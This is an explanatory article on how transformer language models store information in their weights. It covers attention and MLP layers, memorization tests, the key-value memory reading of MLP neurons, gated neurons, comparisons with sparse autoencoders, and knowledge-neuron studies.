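# How transformer weight matrices store information: attention, MLP layers and methods for decomposing them

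## Weight matrices in a transformer and what it means for them to store information

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in nearly all current language models. Given some text, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers, almost all of them in rectangular arrays called weight matrices. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, over trillions of fragments of text, to give the actual next fragment a higher probability. Afterwards the weights stay fixed and the model runs without its training text. It can still recite well-known passages, name the capital of Kenya and make verbs agree with their subjects, so the matrices must store the information it needs to do these things.

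Training has no rule that puts geography in one matrix and grammar in another, so researchers have to work out afterwards which weights hold what. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which aims to recover the algorithms inside a trained network from its weights. Knowing where information is stored also matters outside the field. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, point to the privacy and copyright questions that arise when a model reproduces its training text. Anyone who wants to correct one wrong fact without retraining the model also needs to know which weights to change.

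### From tokens to next-token scores

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and gives each a vector of 768 numbers (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). The length of this vector is called the model's width.

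From here on the model keeps one running vector per token position. A stack of blocks works on it, and each block contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers say feed-forward layer). Papers that give a model "32 layers" usually mean 32 such blocks. Every attention and MLP layer takes the running vector as input and adds its output back, so the vector is always a sum. Researchers call it the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the original embedding plus the output of all previous layers. With $x_0$ for the embedding and $a_l$ and $m_l$ for what the attention and MLP layers of block $l$ add, the final vector after $L$ blocks is

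$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l).$$

Layers can pass information to later layers only through this sum, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each has several heads that run in parallel, and each head has its own share of four matrices: query, key, value and output. At position $i$, a head multiplies the residual stream vector by its query weights $W_Q$. It multiplies the vector at every position $j$ up to and including $i$ by its key weights $W_K$. The dot product of the two results, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, is a score for how much position $i$ should draw on position $j$, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive fractions $a_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head then mixes the vectors in those proportions, after passing them through its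 value weights $W_V$, and sends the mixture through its output weights $W_O$:

$$\text{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_V x_j.$$

The query and key weights affect only where the head attends, and the value and output weights affect only what it writes. Analysts therefore often multiply the first pair into a QK matrix and the second into an OV matrix.

An MLP layer processes each position separately. In the older design a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ maps the vector into a wider hidden layer, a nonlinear function acts on each hidden number, and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the result back to the model's width. Many recent models have a gated version with three matrices instead. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the formula for a model in the style of Meta's Llama:

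$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,[\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x].$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. Each entry of the hidden layer is a neuron. Its input weights are one row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and one row of $W_{\text{up}}$ (in the older design, one row of $W_{\text{in}}$). Its output weights are one column of $W_{\text{down}}$, a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpret a neuron's input and output weights as the key and value of a small memory.

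After the last block comes the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of a token's row with the final residual stream vector is that token's score, or logit, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, the score is a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out as one contribution from the embedding, one from each head and one from each MLP layer. (Models also rescale the vector at each layer. That step has few weights of its own, and the usual analysis folds them into the neighbouring matrix.)

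### Counting the weights

OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a width of 4,096, an MLP width of 11,008, 32 heads and 7.30 billion parameters (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*). Each of the four attention matrices is 4,096 by 4,096 and has 16.8 million weights, for a total of 67 million. Each of the three MLP matrices is 4,096 by 11,008 and has 45 million weights, for a total of 135 million. A block therefore has about 202 million weights, and 67 per cent of them are in the MLP layer. The 32 blocks have 6.5 billion weights in total. Nearly all of the remaining 0.8 billion are in the embedding and the unembedding.

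The MLP layers' two-thirds share of the weights follows from a design convention. Geva and colleagues count $4d^2$ attention weights and $8d^2$ MLP weights per block of width $d$ in the older layout, where the MLP has two matrices and a hidden width of $4d$. A gated MLP has a third matrix, so designers shrink the hidden width to about $\tfrac{8}{3}d$ to keep the MLP total near $8d^2$. For $d = 4{,}096$ that gives 10,923, which Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) round up to 11,008 in *OLMo* because the hardware runs faster with a multiple of 128.

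Some models depart from this ratio. Under grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of key and value weights. The 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) has a width of 5,120, with 40 query heads but only 8 key-value heads. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) counts the weights in an attention layer as $2d^2(1 + K/H)$, where $d$ is the width, $K$ the number of key-value heads and $H$ the number of query heads. By this formula, each of the Olmo model's attention layers has 63 million weights, compared with 105 million if every query head had its own key and value weights. Mixture-of-experts models shift the ratio much further toward the MLPs. They replace each MLP layer with many parallel ones and send each token through only a few. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports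 that the larger model has 114.7 of its 116.8 billion parameters in the MLPs and under one billion in attention.

### Passages, facts and rules

A model learns different kinds of things, and each kind requires a different test to show that the model has learned it. One kind is the verbatim passage, a specific sequence of tokens. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports an extreme case in which Llama 3.1 70B memorized the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

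A model that has learned a fact can use it when the question is reworded. If it has learned that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya, it can finish "The capital of Kenya is", and it can also answer which city the Kenyan parliament sits in or which country is governed from Nairobi. Elhage and colleagues mention something simpler, the tendency of "Obama" to follow "Barack", which they contrast with what grammatical rules would predict. This is an association between two tokens, and a model could have it without storing any other information about Obama.

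General rules apply to inputs that were not in the training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives number sequences as an example, since a model trained on many of them can probably continue one it has never seen.

The standard test of whether a model has stored a passage is extraction, which checks whether the model can complete a training passage word for word from its opening tokens. Carlini and colleagues define a string $s$ as extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contain some $k$-token string $p$ immediately followed by $s$, and the model, when prompted with $p$, produces $s$ by picking the most probable token at every step. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable with four words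 of context. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives the common setting as 50 tokens of prompt and 50 of continuation.

Taken literally, this definition is too broad. A model that can count will continue "101, 102, 103" correctly whether or not it stored that line from its training data. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare the passage's score with the scores of similar passages that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries from after its training cutoff. They claim memorization only if the training passage scores above a threshold based on the unseen passages. To call the passage extractable, they also require that the model be almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

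The second requirement matters because not all memorized text can be reliably extracted. Cooper and colleagues consider a sequence memorized if the model gives it unusually high probability, even if no prompt reliably produces it. A failed extraction test is therefore weak evidence that the text is absent from the weights.

The corresponding test for facts is closed-book recall, in which the model answers a factual question from its weights, with no source text in the prompt. Some questions test storage better than others, because a model can sometimes work out or guess an answer it never learned. Ellis and colleagues try to rule this out with Incompressible Knowledge Probes, a set of questions about facts too obscure for a model to work out by general reasoning.

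### Layers, matrices, heads, neurons and rank-one components

Any claim about where a model stores something needs to specify a unit, and the possible units differ in size by a factor of more than ten thousand. The units in OLMo 2 7B, excluding the embedding and unembedding, are as follows.

| Unit | What it consists of | Weights in each | Number in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | All the matrices of one attention or MLP layer | 67 million or 135 million | 64 |
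| Matrix | One attention or MLP matrix | 16.8 million or 45 million | 224 |
| Head | Its share of the four attention matrices | 2.1 million | 1,024 |
| Neuron | Two rows of input weights and one column of output weights | 12,288 | 352,256 |
| Rank-one component | One input direction and one output direction within a matrix | 8,192 in an attention matrix | Depends on the decomposition |

Layers, matrices, heads and neurons are easy to find because the architecture defines them. But *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) argues that they don't always correspond to single interpretable computations. This is the main reason for looking at rank-one components, which an analyst has to choose.

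A rank-one component is the outer product of two vectors. In two dimensions, for example:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 6 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix takes the dot product of its input with (1, 3) and multiplies (2, 1) by the result. The output is therefore always a multiple of (2, 1), and it depends only on the input's component along (1, 3). For example, the input (1, 1) has dot product 4 with (1, 3), so the output is (8, 4). The input (3, −1) has dot product 0, so the output is zero.

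Any matrix can be written as a sum of outer products in more than one way. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix is the outer product of (1, 0) with itself plus that of (0, 1) with itself. It is also half the outer product of (1, 1) with itself plus half that of (1, −1) with itself. Both sums are exact, so a method that decomposes a weight matrix needs some further criterion to choose between them. The method can also use more outer products than the minimum needed. Bushnaq and colleagues allow more than the matrix has rows or columns.

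### Written, needed, editable

Asking where a model stores a fact involves at least three questions, and an experiment can answer one without answering the others.

One way to define where a fact is stored is by which weights would have different values if the fact had been missing from the training data. The direct test is to train the model with and without the fact and compare the weights, but this takes too much computation for large models. Carlini and colleagues avoid definitions of memorization that work this way because they require training hundreds or thousands of models. Even with unlimited computing power, the answer would be a matter of degree, since a training step on one sentence changes most of the weights a little.

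Another question is which weights the model *needs* to retrieve the fact. The standard tool is ablation, which means removing or zeroing part of the model and measuring what gets worse. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt, notes the probability of the right answer, disables the part, and runs the same prompt again. A large drop in that probability suggests the model needed the part for that prompt.

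The effect of removing a part depends heavily on what replaces its output. Ferrando and colleagues distinguish replacing the output with zeros, with its average over many other prompts, and with the part's output on one other prompt. In their example of the last kind, an MLP output from a different prompt changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". Zeros are the simplest choice, but they can put later layers in a state that never occurs in normal use, so the damage may come from the unusual input rather than the loss of information. Removing a part can also make it look less important than it was, because later layers sometimes compensate for its absence.

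An experimenter can also ablate weights directly by subtracting a rank-one component from its matrix. The effect depends on the input, so a component can be called necessary only for a particular set of inputs. Removing the component above from a larger matrix doesn't change the output for (3, −1), which the component maps to zero, but shifts the output for (1, 1) by (8, 4).

The remaining question is which weights someone can *edit* to change the fact, so that the model outputs Mombasa where it used to output Nairobi and otherwise behaves as before. A successful edit shows that those weights have control over the answer, but not that they stored the old fact.

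Because layers add their outputs to a shared residual stream, the weights where training stored a fact can differ from those whose ablation removes the answer, and from those an editor can change to replace it. Suppose that two MLP layers each add a vector that favours "Nairobi" when the model is asked for Kenya's capital, and either is enough by itself. Ablating just one leaves the answer intact, even though training stored the fact in both. Suppose also that a single attention head carries information about Kenya to the position where the answer appears. Ablating it destroys the answer, although the same head may do this for every country and store nothing about Nairobi. An editor could also change the weights of a later layer that had no part in this, so that it adds a vector that cancels "Nairobi" and favours "Mombasa" whenever Kenya comes up. The model would then answer "Mombasa", although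 the two MLP layers would still store the original association.

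## MLP layers as key-value memories

In the Kenya example, an MLP layer adds a vector that raises the score of "Nairobi" when the prompt asks for the capital. A single neuron could do this if its output weights raised that score and its input weights had a large dot product with the residual stream vector at that point in the prompt and a small one almost everywhere else. The layer would then work like a lookup table, with the input weights as the entry to match (the MLP key) and the output weights as the content to return (the MLP value). In 2020 Geva and colleagues compared the mathematics of an MLP layer with that of such a table, then examined what the keys and values of a trained model contain.

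### The formula and an example

They write the older, two-matrix MLP layer, without its bias terms, as

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Here $x$ is the input as a row vector, the rows $k_i$ of $K$ are the MLP keys, and the rows $v_i$ of $V$ are the MLP values. So $K$ is $W_{\text{in}}$, and $V$ is $W_{\text{out}}$ transposed. The layer's nonlinear function $f$ is ReLU in the model they studied, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero.

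A neural memory is an earlier kind of network component that stores explicit pairs of keys and values. Its formula is

$$\text{MN}(x) = \text{softmax}(xK^\top)\,V.$$

An MLP layer differs from a neural memory only in applying the activation function $f$ to its scores instead of softmax, so its coefficients are not normalised to sum to one.

For the input $x = (1, 2)$ and the keys $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, the dot products are 1, 2 and −1. ReLU turns the −1 into zero, so the MLP layer's output is $v_1 + 2v_2$. A neural memory with the same keys and values would return $0.259\,v_1 + 0.705\,v_2 + 0.035\,v_3$.

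Because an MLP layer doesn't normalise its coefficients, adding a fourth key leaves the other three coefficients unchanged. In a neural memory they would shrink, since the total must stay at one. Many neurons in an MLP layer can therefore contribute fully at once. The layer can also return nothing when no key matches, while a neural memory always returns some mixture of its values.

An attention layer computes its keys and values from the tokens in the prompt, whereas an MLP layer's keys and values are fixed weights. *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019) had already pointed out that replacing ReLU with softmax and removing the biases turns an MLP layer into a form of attention over fixed vectors, and used this to merge the two kinds of layer into one. That design worked, but as Geva and colleagues remark, it explains little about what the MLP layers of an ordinary transformer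 do.

### What activates the keys

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (2021) studied a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters and ReLU neurons, trained on WikiText-103, about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. Each layer had 4,096 neurons, so the model had 65,536 keys. The paper sampled ten keys per layer, or 160 in all.

For each sampled key, they computed the neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training set. "I love dogs" gives three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". They kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activation. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 and labelled each pattern shallow (a repeated word or phrase) or semantic (a shared topic or meaning).

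The annotators found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key. Between 65 and 80 per cent of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. One key in the first layer responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. For a key in layer 5, nearly all of the top prefixes ended in "press", but they were about different things, including players pressing a button, a post-match press conference and a wrestling move called the gorilla press. This key seems to respond to the word more than to any one meaning.

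Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16. A second test on 1,600 keys supported this. Geva and colleagues deleted the first, the last or a random token from each key's top prefixes and measured the change in activation. Deleting the last token had the largest effect, but the effect was weaker in the upper layers, which suggests that keys there depend less on the final word.

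However, a feature had to appear in only three of the 25 prefixes to count as a pattern. Geva and colleagues had in mind a comparison with sentences drawn at random, where three sharing a feature would be surprising. A stricter comparison would use the top 25 prefixes for a random vector, since texts whose residual stream vectors lie near any one direction may well resemble each other.

### What the values predict

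To read an MLP value, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the output embedding (the unembedding) as if it were the final residual stream vector. This ranks the vocabulary by how strongly the value favours each token. They then checked whether the top-ranked token was the one that followed the training prefix that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The two would match if the neuron worked as a complete memory of "after this pattern comes this word".

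They almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate rose from layer 11 onward, to a maximum of 3.5 per cent of neurons. A random token would match only 0.0004 per cent of the time, so keys and values in the upper layers are clearly related, although most neurons failed the test even at the peak.

The test is strict, since it compares one token with one prefix, and some neurons do look like small memories. Geva and colleagues took the 100 values that put the most probability on a single token, 97 of them in layers 11 to 16, and checked each against its key's top 50 prefixes. For 46 of these values, at least one prefix continued with the value's top token. In one of the strongest cases, a layer 15 value has "part" as its top token, and 92 per cent of its key's top prefixes continue with that word, as in "owing in large part". In a weaker case, a value for "jail" matches only 4 per cent.

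"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (Geva et al., 2021) also examined how the neurons in a layer combine, using 4,000 prefixes from outside the training set. A typical prefix activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons (several hundred to about two thousand). In every layer, for at least 68 per cent of prefixes, the top token of the summed output differed from the top token of every individual value vector, so the output is usually a blend of values. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, the word to predict was a common one such as "the" or "of" in 60 per cent of cases, which suggests that single neurons may handle very frequent patterns by themselves.

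### Values as groups of tokens

Two years later, the values got a closer look from Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. This work is history too, since it used the same Wikipedia model and GPT-2, but it gave a clearer account of what adding a value does. Suppose a neuron has activation $m$ and value $v$, and let $e_w$ be the unembedding row for token $w$. If the model made its prediction right after this addition, then

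$$p(w) \propto \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(m\, e_w \cdot v).$$

A neuron with activation $m$ and value vector $v$ multiplies the unnormalized probability of each token $w$ by $\exp(m\, e_w \cdot v)$, where $e_w$ is the token's output embedding. If $e_w \cdot v = 0.5$ and $m = 2$, the factor is $e$, or about 2.7. The activation depends on the prompt, but $e_w \cdot v$ depends only on the model's weights, so one can rank the vocabulary by it without running the model.

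Annotators looked at the top 30 tokens for each of ten random values per layer and marked any pattern shared by at least four of the tokens. The top tokens for one GPT-2 value included "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi", and those for another included "which, whose, whom, where, who". In the Wikipedia model, 55.1 per cent of the top tokens fit a marked pattern, compared with 37 per cent in GPT-2.

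This time the experiment included a control, random vectors of similar size, which scored 22.7 and 16 per cent. A fair amount of the apparent structure therefore comes from the vocabulary and from the annotators' willingness to see patterns. But the random vectors produced different kinds of patterns from the real values. In the Wikipedia model they produced only groups of names, which make up much of its vocabulary. In GPT-2, 4 per cent of the random vectors' tokens fell into groups related by meaning, compared with 24.9 per cent for real values.

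Individual values were also easier to interpret than their sum. Excluding groups of punctuation and very common words, only 11.8 per cent of the top tokens of whole-layer outputs fitted a group in GPT-2, and 19.7 per cent in the Wikipedia model. Reading individual values therefore gives information that is hard to see in the layer's output, but it does not make the layer's prediction readable.

In the 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues also picked ten GPT-2 values that favour polite or harmless words and fixed their activations at 3, which is high for this model. On 1,225 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, while the model became somewhat worse at predicting text in general (perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3). The token lists thus predict the effect of raising a neuron's activation. Geva and colleagues state, however, that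 the method leaves the information in the model unchanged and alters only how strongly the model expresses it.

### Gated neurons have two reading vectors

Most current models have gated MLP layers, the design that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested against the older one. Gating improved predictions at equal size, and Shazeer offered no explanation, attributing the success to "divine benevolence". In the key-value reading, each value then has two reading vectors instead of one key, $g_i$ from $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $u_i$ from $W_{\text{up}}$:

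$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)\, v_i.$$

The layer's output is still a weighted sum of fixed values, but each weight is now a product and can be strongly negative, whereas a ReLU neuron's weight is never negative. With $x = (1, 2)$ again, $g = (0, 1)$ and $u = (1, 0)$, the gate score is 2, SiLU(2) is about 1.76, and $u \cdot x$ is 1, so the neuron adds $1.76\,v$. If $u$ is $(1, -1)$ instead, $u \cdot x$ is −1 and the neuron subtracts $1.76\,v$.

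This makes values harder to interpret. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that reversing the signs of both $u$ and $v$ leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged. Whether a token comes at the top or bottom of a value's list is therefore arbitrary, and interpreting its position requires checking the sign of the activation. For example, a value whose top tokens are all forms of "again" could belong to a neuron that mostly suppresses "again".

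In the 12 models Gerstner and Schütze examined, the two reading vectors of a neuron are usually close to perpendicular. Some of these neurons combine two unrelated conditions, but in others both vectors test for the same thing, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. This is possible because two perpendicular vectors can both be fairly similar to a third, as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are to $(1, 1)$. A neuron that reads both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ has a strongly positive activation only in a quarter of the plane, rather than the half it would cover if it read $(1, 0)$ twice, so its match is more precise. In OLMo-7B, both reading vectors of one such neuron in layer 28 indicate "well" as the next word, and its highest activation in the researchers' sample came on "Oh", just before "well".

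There is a way to get back to one key per value. When the gate score is large, SiLU barely changes it, and the activation is close to

$$(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[\big((u+g)\cdot x\big)^2 - \big((u-g)\cdot x\big)^2\right].$$

A strongly positive activation therefore needs an input close to the sum of the two reading vectors, and a strongly negative one needs an input close to their difference. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) treat each gated neuron as two features, each with one effective key. The first feature adds the value and the second subtracts it. This approximation works for strong activations but fails for weak ones, because SiLU is slightly negative when the gate score is slightly negative, which flips the sign of the output. Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in OLMo-7B where this sign flip seems to matter. The neuron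 normally removes "again" from the prediction but reinforces it when "again" is only weakly present.

### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoder features

By the time models had gated neurons, many researchers had stopped trying to interpret individual neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to express a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, has one meaning.

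Few had checked how much better these features are than the neurons they replaced. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran both through SAEBench, a set of benchmarks designed for sparse autoencoders. They used five models, from Pythia-70M to Gemma-2-9B, and treated each neuron's activation as a feature and its MLP value as the feature's direction. In one variant they kept only the ten strongest neurons at each token and set the rest to zero. They also scored a randomly initialised network. The scores for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B were:

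| Test | Autoencoder features | All neurons | Ten strongest neurons | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic description (higher is better) | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Sparse probing (higher is better) | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Spurious correlation removal (higher is better) | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

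In the automatic description test, GPT-4o summarizes when a feature is active, then uses the summary to predict which of 14 new texts will activate the feature. Sparse probing tests whether a handful of features is enough to classify text, for example by sentiment. The absorption test measures how much a simple concept, such as "starts with S", is split across several features. The last test deletes features to separate two entangled concepts, such as gender and profession, by removing one of them. Ye and colleagues warn that its scores are unstable.

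The autoencoder scores better on description and correlation removal, and the neurons score better on absorption. Results for Llama-3.1-8B are similar, with description scores of 0.817 for the autoencoder and 0.807 for the ten strongest neurons. The margins of error on the description scores are around 0.25, far larger than the gaps between the two methods. The neurons also reproduce the layer's output exactly because they are the layer, an advantage the table does not show. The Gemma autoencoder accounts for only 70 per cent of the variance.

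In the last column, an untrained network scores 0.679 on description and beats the trained model's ten strongest neurons on sparse probing. Since an untrained network can nearly pass these benchmarks, they give both sides only weak evidence that anything is interpretable.

In a human check, one of the researchers examined 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B without knowing which were which, looking at the ten texts that activated each most. Of these, 36 neurons and 35 autoencoder features had no clear pattern. This supports the claim that most neurons are hard to read, at least in this layer and by this method, but not the claim that autoencoder features are easier. In the Wikipedia model, by contrast, annotators found a pattern for every key, though their threshold of three prefixes in 25 was more lenient and the model was much smaller. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse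 in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since strengthened the case for neurons, reporting that they are as sparse a basis for circuit analysis as autoencoder features.

### How far the analogy goes

For a given input, an MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of its values weighted by their activations, plus a bias in models that have one. Dividing the layer into neurons is also less arbitrary than splitting a bare matrix into outer products. The nonlinear function acts on each hidden number separately, so mixing the hidden numbers before applying it and undoing the mixing afterwards generally gives a different layer. However, multiplying a ReLU neuron's key by three and dividing its value by three doesn't change the layer's output, so the length of a key means little by itself.

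But the same sum holds for an MLP layer with random weights, so it isn't evidence that a trained network has stored something in its keys and values. That evidence has to come from experiments, which support some parts of the analogy better than others. In small models, many keys respond to recognisable patterns and many values favour recognisable groups of tokens. There is much less evidence that a value favours the token that follows its key's pattern, with a match of 3.5 per cent at best.

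The lookup table comparison also leaves out the processing that happens before the lookup. An MLP key matches a residual stream vector that attention and earlier MLP layers have modified, so no fixed list of words triggers it. *MemoryLLM* (2026) lists this among the main limitations of the key-value reading, along with the work of searching text for each key's triggers. Values are hard to interpret too, because ranking the vocabulary shows only what a value would do to the prediction if no further layers followed. In a lower layer, a value with a meaningless token list may still carry information that later layers use.

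A neuron can hold more than one item. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split the weight vectors of single neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into several directions, each tied to its own set of tokens. Removing one direction from a neuron's weights suppressed part of the neuron's behaviour and left the rest largely unchanged.

A neuron that activates strongly on "The capital of Kenya is" and has a value that favours "Nairobi" does not necessarily store that fact, because it may only strengthen a prediction that other weights have made. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron of this kind in layer 28 of OLMo-7B. Its key and value are both easy to interpret, and it predicts "review" when "review" is already present in the residual stream. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write in roughly a direction they also read, and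 in layers 7 to 11 about half do. Such neurons may do more than amplify, because related concepts can have similar vectors. Gerstner and Schütze suggest, but have not tested, that some of them help recall facts, for example by turning "Ireland" into "Dublin".

The value could also favour African capitals in general, with Nairobi near the top of the list. Then the neuron would supply the category, and the choice of Nairobi over Kampala would come from the hundreds of other neurons active at the same time. The token list alone can't show which is true. An experimenter would have to check whether "Nairobi" was already in the residual stream before this layer, then silence the neuron and see whether the answer changes for Kenya but not for Uganda. Work on "knowledge neurons" aimed at roughly this kind of test.

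## Whether a fact sits in one neuron or in many

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) makes the strongest claim for single neurons, arguing that a handful of them express each fact. It gives a procedure for finding these neurons and shows that switching them off or amplifying them changes how readily a model produces the fact.

Whether particular neurons store a fact depends on which of three properties is meant. A fact is *localised* if the same few neurons carry it however the question is worded, so that removing them removes the fact and little else. A computation is *sparse* if a small share of the model's neurons is enough for any one input, even if different inputs need different neurons. A neuron is *readable* if a short description covers when it activates or what it adds to the residual stream. A fact can have readable neurons without being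 localised. Suppose three hundred neurons each push a model a little toward "Nairobi", some because the text concerns Kenya and others because the answer should be a capital or an African city. Each neuron would be easy to describe, but no small group would hold the fact.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues studied BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of the gap. Their version has 12 blocks with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, for a total of 36,864. A typical prompt was "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a gap. Their dataset contained 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, such as capital or place of birth, with an average of eight or nine wordings per relation.

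They scored each neuron by a method called integrated gradients. Starting with the neuron's activation at zero, they raised it in 20 steps to its normal value and added up the gradients of the right answer's probability along the way. With $\bar w$ for the normal activation and $P(w)$ for the probability of the right answer when the activation is $w$, the score is

$$\text{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar w)\, d\alpha.$$

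Since the formula varies only one neuron, the integral equals $P(\bar w) - P(0)$. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 with the neuron at zero, the neuron scores 0.15. The score therefore measures the effect of ablating the neuron, and gives no direct evidence of where training stored the fact.

A neuron can also score highly because it helps with the wording of a prompt. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the top score on each prompt, then kept only those selected for a large enough share of the prompts expressing the same fact. The required share started at 70 per cent, and they adjusted it in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact fell between two and five. The final average, 4.13, is poor evidence of how many neurons a fact takes up, because the procedure was set up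 to produce an average in that range.

When Dai and colleagues selected neurons by attribution score, two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. When they selected neurons for being highly active, the overlaps were 2.85 and 1.92, so the attribution score picks out something more specific than general activity.

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Doing the same to the highly active neurons changed it by less than 2 per cent. In text from the web, the knowledge neurons were also more active on sentences that stated the fact. For Ireland and Dublin, they were most active on sentences stating that Dublin is the capital and much less active on tourist copy that only mentioned both places.

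However, a 29 per cent fall takes a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, which will often leave "Dublin" as the top answer. Most of the support for the answer must come from elsewhere in the model. Editing facts through these neurons also had limited success. Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's embedding from each neuron's MLP value and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the top answer in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

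The results were clearer for whole relations. Zeroing the MLP values of the 20 neurons that came up most often for place of birth doubled perplexity on birthplace prompts but raised it by only about 1 per cent on other relations. A small group of neurons may therefore matter a good deal for a type of question even if it doesn't store the individual answers.

### The same method finds grammar

If the method locates facts, it should give different results on material that isn't factual. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests this by applying the method to grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses".

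In BERT, Niu and colleagues' search found two neurons, one for singular and one for plural. It identified the plural neuron, in the tenth of the twelve layers, for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those". Suppressing this neuron made plural words less likely, including words not used in the search, such as "both" and "several". The neurons for grammar and for facts also looked similar in their location (the top layers) and in how strict the thresholds had to be to find them.

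This shows that the method isn't specific to facts. It doesn't refute the claim that some neurons help to store facts, since a model could store grammar in the same way. The procedure finds neurons with a strong and consistent influence on one word's probability, whatever the reason, and sometimes the reason is shallow. For example, suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but usually comes before plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns" and not knowledge, though this is partly a dispute over what to call knowledge.

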